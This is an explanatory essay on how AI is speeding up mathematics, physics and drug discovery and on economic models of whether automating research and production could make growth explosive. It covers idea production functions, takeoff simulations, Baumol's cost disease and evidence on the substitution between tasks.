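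AI has also contributed to more ordinary papers. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found the first version of an algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard to solve even approximately. The authors simplified both and wrote the paper. People contributed more of the ideas to *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026). Its author had a proof for one special kind of network and gave it to GPT-6 Astra, which extended the result to all networks. The author also wondered whether a colleague's method could solve a related problem, and Astra quickly worked out part of the answer and identified the main remaining obstacle.

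Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no equipment and a computer can check a finished proof. Researchers check proofs in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from the ones before. A system that fails on nine problems out of ten is still very useful in mathematics because each failure uses only some computing time, whereas a failed idea in medicine can take up years of a clinical trial.

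The practical effects have been small so far. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, and some improve only slightly on old methods. The day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted a faster way to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The key idea came from an Anthropic model. For a list of n numbers, the number of steps grows as n^1.9992 instead of roughly n². For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, and any overhead could easily wipe out the gain.

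Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, but human understanding has become the bottleneck. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, found OpenAI's proof almost impossible to read. She needed several weeks, the help of other experts and an AI model to understand it. Formal checking also takes time. On September 9, OpenAI's models produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The version that a computer could check wasn't finished until October 16, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical blog post that quotes the company's announcement.

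How much AI has accelerated mathematics therefore depends on the goal. AI can now do most of the tasks involved in proving known conjectures. But if the goal is to give people new ideas they can use elsewhere, the work also includes reading and explaining, which have sped up much less.

### Fields that depend on experiments

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* expects fields further from pure deduction to resist AI more. Physics is partly protected because several theories can be mathematically sound, and only experiments can show which is true.

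In a recent attempt at a quantum theory of gravity, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra's input and output to calculate a process involving two gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Chandrasekaran obtained a finite answer where traditional methods had given an infinite one. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* quotes one physicist who thought the work would once have taken years and now probably took months. Another said it did not come close to a theory of quantum gravity, and an astrophysicist objected that it contained no testable hypotheses. AI can evidently speed up such calculations a great deal, but physicists need more than faster calculations to find out whether a theory is right.

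Better software for analyzing experiments has brought more clearly measurable gains. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, software works out which particles each collision produced. A team under Joosep Pata trained a neural network to replace rules physicists had written by hand, many more than 15 years ago. ERR Novaator's *Tehisaru päästab suurpõrguti andmelaviini alla mattumisest* reports that the average processing time for a collision event fell from 110 to 20 milliseconds, partly because the network runs on graphics processors. The new method also uses about a fortieth of the energy.

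The team trained the network on simulated collisions, where physicists know exactly what happened, and then checked it against real data. But faster analysis does not make the accelerator produce collisions sooner. An upgrade due in the 2030s will increase the data up to tenfold. If processing time rises in proportion, the new method will take nearly twice as long in total as the old one does now. AI will help physicists process the extra data, but when the upgrade is ready will still depend on construction.

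In biology, AI can sometimes replace a laboratory measurement. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that experiments at their current rate would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. They caution that experiments also reveal things AlphaFold does not, such as how a protein folds into its shape.

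Jones points out that this gain has not sped up drug design nearly as much, because a protein's shape is only one of many things researchers need to know. They still have to find a molecule that acts on the protein strongly enough without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold has nevertheless changed what biologists study. Hill and Stein (2026), whose study is discussed in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), found that basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with those whose structure was already known.

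Evidence from science as a whole is less encouraging about the range of research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers published since 1980, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. The gap in publications probably overstates AI's effect on output, since productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it. The narrowing may reflect a pull towards topics with plenty of data. In drug discovery, older studies found that AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and at companies whose experts could filter out false leads.

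Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how long the later stages of drug development take. On September 9, 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large study that normally precedes approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. This final stage alone would last several times as long as AI took to get from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis.

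Better AI cannot simply skip this wait, because doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and see what happens to their lungs. Regulators add further delays. Even during the COVID emergency, a key US meeting about Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice.

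Long trials delay each drug but do not by themselves limit how many drugs arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many good candidates, ten times as many drugs could reach patients after the initial wait, provided companies could pay for the trials and find enough participants. AI could also choose candidates better. If one in five succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. The delay is more damaging when researchers need the results of one trial to design the next treatment.

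Faster research could also make companies less ambitious. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps rivals replace a successful product sooner. When AI does a large share of the research, the shorter period of monopoly profits can lead companies to choose smaller, safer improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster, because discoveries come more often.

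### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, despite such obstacles, AI will probably compress a century of technical progress into a decade. They use the idea production function with Bloom and colleagues' values of λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, which give returns to research effort of only 0.31.

Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year since 1930. With these values, that produces technical progress of

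(3/4 × 4 percent) ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year,

or a 3.5-fold improvement in a century. Progress would have to be ten times as fast to achieve this in a decade. Effort would first have to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 3/4 is 10. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the usual rate, to make up for the growing difficulty of research. Over ten years, effort rises about 620-fold.

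MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. Their conservative scenario starts when AI contributes as much thinking to research as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. Training runs stop growing, but each year the computing power available to run AI doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress.

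Solving the equation exactly gives about 280 years. It also implies that effort growing at a steady rate must rise about 2,700-fold to produce a century of progress. Both corrections are small next to a ten-million-fold increase.

Experiments are a much bigger problem for the calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this by giving thinking a weight of 70 percent in research and physical inputs, such as laboratories and manual work, 30 percent. If the physical inputs do not grow, the initial jump in thinking has to be almost four times larger, and thinking then has to grow 43 percent faster than before. To be cautious, they assume that a century of progress needs a 10,000-fold increase in AI research effort, which is still far below the increase they expect.

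But this test assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so enough thinking could make up for any shortage of laboratories. The table instead applies Jones's elasticity of one half to MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation. It assumes that thinking is free and unlimited, that the research budget keeps growing by 4 percent a year, and that laboratories can spend all of it on tasks that AI cannot speed up.

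| Share of today's research spending on tasks that AI cannot speed up | Years of ordinary progress in a decade |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23 |
| 30% | 38 |
| 15% | 65 |
| 7% | 100 |

With MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure of 30 percent, a decade would bring nearly four decades of progress, which is a large acceleration but well short of a century. To reach a century without a larger budget, AI would have to shrink the part of research it cannot speed up, bringing it down to about 7 percent of today's spending.

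MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think AI could reduce how much physical experiments slow research. Simulations could replace many experiments in fields such as materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. AI could also reanalyse old data and devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most informative experiments. They add that average progress can speed up even if some fields don't, so fast progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine. This last argument is weaker, because the mathematical results of 2026 have had little practical effect so far.

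The limit is harder to overcome when experiments must be done one after another. Trammell suggested an alternative equation to MacAskill and Moorhouse, in which every tenfold increase in researchers adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase raises technical progress from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year. That is only somewhat more than the 15 percent needed for a tenfold acceleration, and the equation leaves out the growing difficulty of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear under these assumptions.

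The physical side of research could eventually grow much faster than 4 percent a year if robots built and ran laboratories. New power plants and high-tech factories now take one to three years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can each build another in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to building more. Their number would grow by 32 percent a year, not far below the 40 percent growth in research effort that sustains a tenfold acceleration. But people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, and slow permitting could delay construction, so this growth would start well after AI had cut the cost of intellectual work.

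## Growth models in which automated research makes the economy accelerate

Calculations like MacAskill and Moorhouse's take the growth of research effort as given and estimate how much progress results. In an actual economy, progress also increases funding for research, because better technology raises output and a richer country can buy more laboratory equipment. This matters little while people do the research, since more funding doesn't quickly lead to more scientists. If machines do the research, a richer economy can buy more of them, and they improve technology and raise output again. Growth models show how strong this feedback loop has to be for growth to keep accelerating by itself, which is what "explosive" means here unless another definition is given.

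### The loop between output and research

The simplest model combines an equation for production with one for research. Production follows

Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where Y is output, A is TFP, K is the stock of capital and L is the number of workers. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about one-third today, and it can also stand for the share of production tasks that machines do.

Research follows the idea production function, with machines doing a share f of the tasks and people doing the rest:

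g = θ (K^f L^(1−f))^λ A^(−β).

As before, g is the growth rate of technology, λ reflects the gain from extra research effort, β reflects how quickly research gets harder, and θ sets the scale.

If people save and invest a steady fraction of their income, capital grows in proportion to output in the long run. Putting this into the production equation gives

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)) L.

When α is one-third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually leads to 1.5 percent more capital. The gain exceeds 1 percent because some of the extra output becomes machines, which raise output further. Research then follows

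g ∝ A^(λf/(1−α) − β) L^λ.

The exponent of A decides what happens. The term λf/(1−α) measures how much better technology helps research by paying for more machines, while β measures how much harder the remaining problems are. If λf/(1−α) is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and growth is explosive, even with a fixed population. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If β is larger, progress lasts only as long as the population grows, and technology improves in the long run at the rate

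g = λn / (β − λf/(1−α)),

where n is population growth.

Bloom and colleagues' values are λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If people do all the research, TFP grows 0.75 ÷ 2.4 = 0.31 times as fast as the population. If machines do all of it and α is still one-third, λf/(1−α) is 1.125, and TFP grows 0.75 ÷ (2.4 − 1.125) = 0.59 times as fast as the population. Fully automating research therefore nearly doubles the long-run growth rate of technology but doesn't make growth explosive. Machines would also have to do about 69 percent of production for growth to become explosive, because 0.75 ÷ (1 − 0.69) is just above 2.4.

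The table shows the long-run growth of output per person for other combinations, if the population grows by 1 percent a year.

| Share of production done by machines | People do all research | Machines do half of research | Machines do all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 65% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| 85% | 2.1% | explosive | explosive |

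With λ/β at one-third, automating all research raises technological growth from a third of population growth to half of it. Trammell and Korinek get similar results from a model in which extra machines cannot make up for a shortage of workers in production. The United States has achieved 2 percent a year, well above a third of its population growth, because the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, which cannot continue forever.

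These are long-run rates, and the transition could be much faster. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American output, so companies could afford many times that number of virtual researchers. They might also use the burst of progress to work out how to automate production.

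The result is sensitive to the returns to research, λ/β. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that these returns are about 0.6 instead of one-third, after accounting for the decline in researchers' average ability as more people enter the profession. AI would avoid this decline because a company can copy its best model. With returns of 0.6 and fully automated research, growth is explosive once machines do 40 percent of production, not far above today's share of one-third.

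The example also treats AI as ordinary capital that does not become more efficient. The economy can buy more computers to do research, but each one does the same amount of research as before. In fact, algorithms and chips have improved much faster than technology in general, and the example leaves out the feedback loop that most forecasts of rapid change depend on, in which AI research improves AI.

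### Growth from machines that do people's jobs

The economist Robin Hanson found, using a model without automated research, that growth could speed up tenfold. In the model, computers become steadily cheaper, and eventually it pays to use them for all the work that people do. Hanson (1998) announced an early version in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives the details.

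Hanson's example gives human labour a weight of 25 percent in production, ordinary computers 2 percent and other capital 50 percent. The population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year. Growth before machine intelligence is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year.

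When computers take over human work, their weight rises from 2 to 27 percent, and growth becomes

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Computers were getting cheaper all along, but at first this affected only 2 percent of production. If people keep jobs with a weight of 5 percent, perhaps because customers want a human to serve them, output doubles every 27 months.

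Growth in this model is very fast but steady, because computers get cheaper at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, shifting one percentage point of weight from people to machines made growth explosive. A model this sensitive cannot give a precise forecast, because nobody can measure its inputs that accurately.

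Hanson defended such high growth rates by pointing to an earlier projection from historical trends. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That has not happened, although Hanson had warned that the uncertainty was large.

If machines could do all production, they could build more machines without people. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest example, the level of technology is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve, and any steady improvement in technology makes the growth rate itself keep rising.

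Land and raw materials would limit this acceleration, but perhaps not soon. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income. If their share were fixed at 5 percent and machines did everything else, each 1 percent of technological progress would add 20 percent to output instead of 1.5 percent. Growth would be steady if technology improved at a steady rate, and explosive if machines also did the research. If machines cannot substitute for scarce resources, growth could eventually slow. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because resources would have to become a much larger share of costs before they constrained growth.

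### What past automation implies

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones proved a slightly more general version of the condition λf/(1−α) > β. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), their paper, distinguishes between growth rates that rise without limit while output stays finite at every date, and output that becomes infinite by a particular date. Automating all production while technology improves steadily leads to the first. Automating research can lead to the second, and under their condition this can happen even if machines do not do every task.

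In one of their examples, machines do half of the tasks in production and half in research, which can be enough for infinite output. But that example uses a β of one half, so research gets harder much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues found. With Bloom and colleagues' values, the same amount of automation produces growth per person of only 0.9 percent in the table above. Aghion and colleagues point out that an AI might master far more existing knowledge than any person can, but would still find few easy discoveries if people have already made most of them.

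The production equation also fits the past poorly. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, which should have raised α and therefore growth, but growth and capital's share of income were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues can explain this stability if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. In their simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks automated approaches 100 percent, but growth settles at 2 percent a year and capital earns only about a third of income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on what machines cannot yet do.

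Evidence from a much longer period gives more support to the idea of a loop. For most of human history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Trammell and Korinek note that the same equations apply with people in place of machines, and these equations imply the kind of accelerating growth the world seems to have had. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra income into extra machines without waiting for a generation to grow up. However, data on the distant past are poor, and better institutions may explain some of the acceleration.

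### How cheap AI workers would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use this history as evidence for the models. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. Their condition for accelerating growth when machines do everything is

λ/β + α > 1,

where α now measures how much output rises when the economy adds more machines of every kind, including AI workers. It is the earlier condition with f set to one and the terms rearranged. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for λ/β, α has to be above 0.68. An economy that can copy all its factories and workers should be able to double its output by doubling them, which means an α of one. Growth would then accelerate even if research were much harder than Bloom and colleagues estimate.

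Erdil and Besiroglu then leave out technological progress altogether. They assume that an economy saves part of its output and spends it on AI workers and ordinary capital at fixed prices. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI that does the work of an average American costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the fraction of output saved. Their best guess was that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, which would have cost about $15,000 at the chip prices they used. A saving rate of 20 percent is then enough, and many rich countries have saved that much.

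If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, the AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. A tenfold fall in chip prices would offset this. Erdil and Besiroglu cite prices halving every 2.5 years, and at that rate the fall would take about eight years.

The estimate covers only computing, and leaving out robots is a bigger gap. An industrial spot-welding robot costs about $100,000, according to the review. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83 percent, which no country could sustain. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the calculation works much better for an economy of office work than for one that also includes building houses and caring for the sick.

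Automation could cause a burst of growth even if it had no effect on the long-run growth rate. Suppose AI does 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Output then rises 100-fold once people have moved to the remaining tasks. Growth averages 58 percent a year if that takes ten years, but less than 10 percent if it takes fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than the others, partly because it assumes practically unlimited AI labour.

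They also examine nine objections, including regulation, and judge it unlikely that rules on AI would prevent explosive growth. England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints until Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s. This suggests that countries find it hard to contain a profitable technology. It is weaker evidence about how fast the technology changes an economy, since decades of partly effective rules would be enough to keep growth below 30 percent a year.

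Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They stress that most standard models predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models all assume that AI can replace people this broadly, which is the main point in dispute.

### Simulating the path to full automation

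In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) models the transition instead of the long run. The model estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

The model measures AI development in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do a fifth of them. Companies can close this gap by spending more, buying better chips and developing better algorithms. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate equations for the production of goods, research on chips and research on software.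 AI takes over more of the work in all three as training runs grow, so each step towards full automation can make the next one faster.

In Davidson's central scenario, crossing the gap takes about five years with AI's help and about 12 without it. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median is about three years, with an 80 percent range from under one year to more than 12. The time also depends on how much harder full automation is than partial automation, and Davidson considers anything from a 10-fold to a 100-million-fold gap plausible.

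The model leaves out data shortages and most delays between developing AI and using it. After allowing for its limitations, Davidson kept the median at three years but gave a one-in-ten chance that the transition would take more than 20 years. These figures are for when AI could take over the work, which may be well before firms reorganise and output grows.

### Several technologies that improve one another

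Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give a general condition for explosive growth rather than a simulation. They model research as a network of sectors. Better algorithms and chips make AI workers more productive, and those workers can then help with research on algorithms, chips and the technology used in the rest of the economy. When output rises, companies can also buy more chips, which run more AI workers in every sector. Growth is explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

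*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by the same authors, lists three kinds of information that settle the question: labour's share of income, the returns to research in each field, and the share of each sector's tasks that AI does. By its calculations, AI doing 8 percent of the tasks in every sector would be enough to double the economy's growth rate, and 13 percent would be enough to make growth explosive.

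A simplified version of the model shows how such small numbers can be enough. In this version, AI does a share f of the work that people now do in every sector. The effective number of AI workers is the quality of software times the quality of chips times spending on chips, which grows with output. Suppose total labour, human and AI, rises by 1 percent everywhere. The table shows the sum of the eventual effects on the number of AI workers, using returns to research of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.31 for other technology.

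| What extra labour improves | Increase in AI workers |
|---|---|
| AI software | 1% |
| Chips | 5% |
| Output, because more labour makes more goods | 1% |
| Output, because other technology improves | 0.47% |
| Total | 7.47% |

AI does only a share f of the work, so a 7.47 percent increase in AI workers raises total labour by f × 7.47 percent. If that is more than the 1 percent that started the process, each round is bigger than the last. The threshold is therefore

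f = 1 ÷ 7.47 = 13.4 percent.

This is close to the published figure. In the simplified version, the growth rate doubles at about 7 percent automation, also close to the published 8. The growth rate rises slowly at first and then steeply as automation increases, because each round of the loop adds to all the others. After the doubling at 7 percent, roughly another 6 points of automation remove any limit on the growth rate.

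Chips account for two-thirds of the total. The return of 5 on chip research comes from the history of Moore's Law. It leaves out any help the industry got from discoveries elsewhere, and it depends on the assumption that chips can keep improving as they have. If the return were 1, the threshold would be 29 percent. If chips stopped improving, it would be 40 percent.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematics by Halperin and Houlden, is more cautious about individual feedback loops. It puts the chance at about 50 percent that better software alone would sustain an acceleration once AI research is automated, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. Progress could accelerate even if no single loop were enough, because the loops reinforce one another.

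In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simplified version of the model, fully automating software research contributes exactly 1 to the total that must exceed 1. Automating 5 percent of the work in the other sectors adds 5 percent of their combined 6.47, or 0.32, which brings the total to 1.32.

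The result therefore depends heavily on the returns to research in AI software. If a limited supply of chips for experiments holds these returns to 0.5, the total is 0.82 and growth is not explosive. But raising automation elsewhere from 5 to 8 percent would be enough to make it explosive. Explosive growth is much easier to reach when the model includes the rest of the economy than with software alone, because growing output relieves the shortage of chips.

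### The assumptions behind the low thresholds

The baseline model's most important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If AI does 13 percent of tasks, making those tasks more and more plentiful can raise output without limit, even though people still do the other 87 percent. With a lower elasticity, the automated tasks would matter less and less as they became cheap. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important, and a second version of their model includes them. In that version, growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

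Aghion and colleagues abandoned the same assumption, an elasticity of one, because it did not fit the twentieth century. Machines took over far more than 13 percent of what people once did, and growth did not explode. Davidson and colleagues could reply that past automation did not create the same feedback loops, since a tractor cannot design a better tractor. This is a good reason to expect AI to have a larger effect than tractors, but it does not resolve the problem that each automated task became a smaller part of the economy.

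The model also assumes that the returns to research measured for human scientists will hold for vastly larger numbers of AI workers. It counts a task as automated only if AI can do it without a person, so the threshold is harder to reach than it sounds.

The thresholds are a poor guide to timing. Davidson and colleagues point out that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach infinite output, and they describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

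Korinek, who co-wrote the paper, has since moved to the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with a large stake in the question, and helped build a model there of the economy to 2030. Its results are much less dramatic than the paper's. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate that growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 if AI is then doing almost half of today's cognitive work. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable expectation, even though they expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively.

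### What infinite output can and cannot mean

When output in a model becomes infinite by a certain date, the equations must stop describing the economy before then. The result still shows that no force in the model is strong enough to keep growth from speeding up. Something outside the model has to do that, such as a shortage of energy, a limit to how good technology can get, or the time it takes to build a factory.

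Suppose the economy initially grows at 3 percent a year, and each 1 percent increase in output raises the growth rate by half a percent of its current value. Output becomes infinite after 67 years, but the growth rate takes 33 years just to double to 6 percent. It reaches 30 percent after 60 years, when the economy is 100 times its original size. Output then goes from that level to infinity in less than seven years. An economist could accept this forecast for the first 60 years without accepting it for the last seven.

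The date of the singularity also depends on the initial growth rate. If each 1 percent improvement raises the growth rate by 0.15 percent of its current value, an economy that starts at 2 percent growth reaches infinity in 333 years, while AI software that already triples in efficiency every year gets there in about six. A model can therefore produce a singularity within a few years even if its feedback loops are only slightly stronger than a singularity requires, as long as they run through a technology that is already improving very fast.

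Physical limits allow a great deal of growth before that date. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. If each unit of output kept needing as much energy as it does today, the economy could double about 12 times before using all of that energy, which would take a little over 30 years at 30 percent growth a year.

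## How tasks that stay slow could hold growth down

Davidson and colleagues estimate that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of tasks, but only if enough cheap AI work can make up for a shortage of anything else. If it can't, tasks that stay slow could hold growth down through what economists call Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones take up more and more of the workers and spending, so the economy's growth increasingly depends on them.

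Suppose an economy makes only cars and school lessons, people want the two in fixed proportions, and half the workers make each at first. Output per car worker rises by 4 percent a year, while teaching never becomes more productive. The economy initially grows by 2 percent a year. After 35 years, car workers are about four times as productive, so only a fifth of the workforce still makes cars and growth has fallen to 0.8 percent. After 70 years, 6 percent of workers make cars and growth is 0.2 percent. Lessons also become much more expensive relative to cars, because schools have to pay enough to keep teachers who could work in car factories.

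Growth need not fade if machines also take over the slow work, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Jones and Liu (2022) model machines that take over new tasks while getting better at the ones they already do, which makes those existing tasks a smaller part of spending. They show that these opposing effects can leave overall growth steady.

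Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computing got cheaper so fast that businesses spend a smaller share of their income on it than they did in 2000.

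### The gain from doing some work infinitely well

Suppose AI became infinitely good at work that now accounts for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. Jones and Tonetti show that output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This follows from the standard formula for combining tasks. When σ is below one, each task enters that formula with a negative exponent, so a task in infinite supply adds zero to the sum. Only the other tasks, with their combined share of 1 − s, still limit output.

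Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. Labour earns about two-thirds of all income, and Jones and Tonetti treat half of that, a third of all income, as pay for cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer. The table shows how much output would rise in each case. The last column adds a possibility the formula leaves out, that everyone who did the cognitive work moves to physical work and doubles the workforce there, using the same machines as before.

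| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Infinitely good software | Infinitely good cognitive work | The same, if cognitive workers move to physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 368% |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, perfect and unlimited cognitive work would make the economy just under a fifth larger. At 0.75, output would more than triple, and as the elasticity approaches one, the gain becomes infinite. The size of the gain therefore depends more on the elasticity than on any detail of what AI can do.

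Even the low figure, a 19 percent gain within ten years, would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the usual 2 percent for a decade. The gain also depends on whether displaced workers move to other jobs. The formula treats them as idle forever, which is too pessimistic. The 48 percent in the last column is optimistic, because it assumes that former accountants build houses as well as builders do.

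A later article by Charles Jones treats cognitive work as half of all inputs instead of a third, and again finds a gain of 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives this result with an elasticity of 0.2, but with 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent. Conversable Economist's author, who is managing editor of the journal that published the article, expects such changes to take a few decades.

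### The evidence on substitution

Most of the evidence on σ comes from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review of many such studies that argues for a mean of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits because firms respond to higher wages partly by automating more tasks, so the measured elasticity includes automation as well as any shift from one task to another. Substitution would be harder if the set of automated tasks were fixed.

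The estimates support a σ below one, but not a precise value. If σ were as high as 0.7, infinitely good cognitive work would make the economy about 2.6 times as large, even if the displaced workers stayed idle. Evidence from research teams, which Benjamin Jones used for his calculations about laboratories, suggests a σ of about one half.

These figures measure how people and firms respond to ordinary changes in wages and prices, not how they would respond if a third of all work became free. Firms might redesign their products to use far more cognitive work and less of everything else, as publishers did when sending text became almost free. Or they might run out of uses for additional cognitive work, which would make substitution harder than it is today.

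The falling income share of computers is a more direct test, because their price collapsed. If the elasticity of substitution is below one and computers keep doing the same tasks, their share should fall as they get cheaper. Computers also took on new tasks, which should have raised their share, so the decline is fairly strong evidence that the elasticity is below one. But this evidence covers only one technology, which could not learn new work by itself.

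### How much past growth came from automation

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti also need to know how fast machines have taken over new tasks. In their framework, a firm gives a task to machines once that is cheaper than using people. The switch adds nothing to productivity at first, because at that moment both cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines get better at the task faster than people would have. TFP growth is therefore

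baseline growth + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

Baseline growth combines people's improvement at their tasks with progress from other sources, such as better products.

Official statistics cover TFP and income shares, but no agency has counted how many tasks machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that businesses needed both in 1950 and now. Deep Research then estimated how much of each task machines did in various years.

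By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

This turns out to explain nearly all of the growth. When machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. With σ at 0.3, this effect comes to

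1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 2.4 percent a year.

Labour's productivity, adjusted for its share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. That leaves baseline growth of about −0.1 percent. Since machines earned 35 percent of income on average, they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the measured TFP growth of 1.2 percent.

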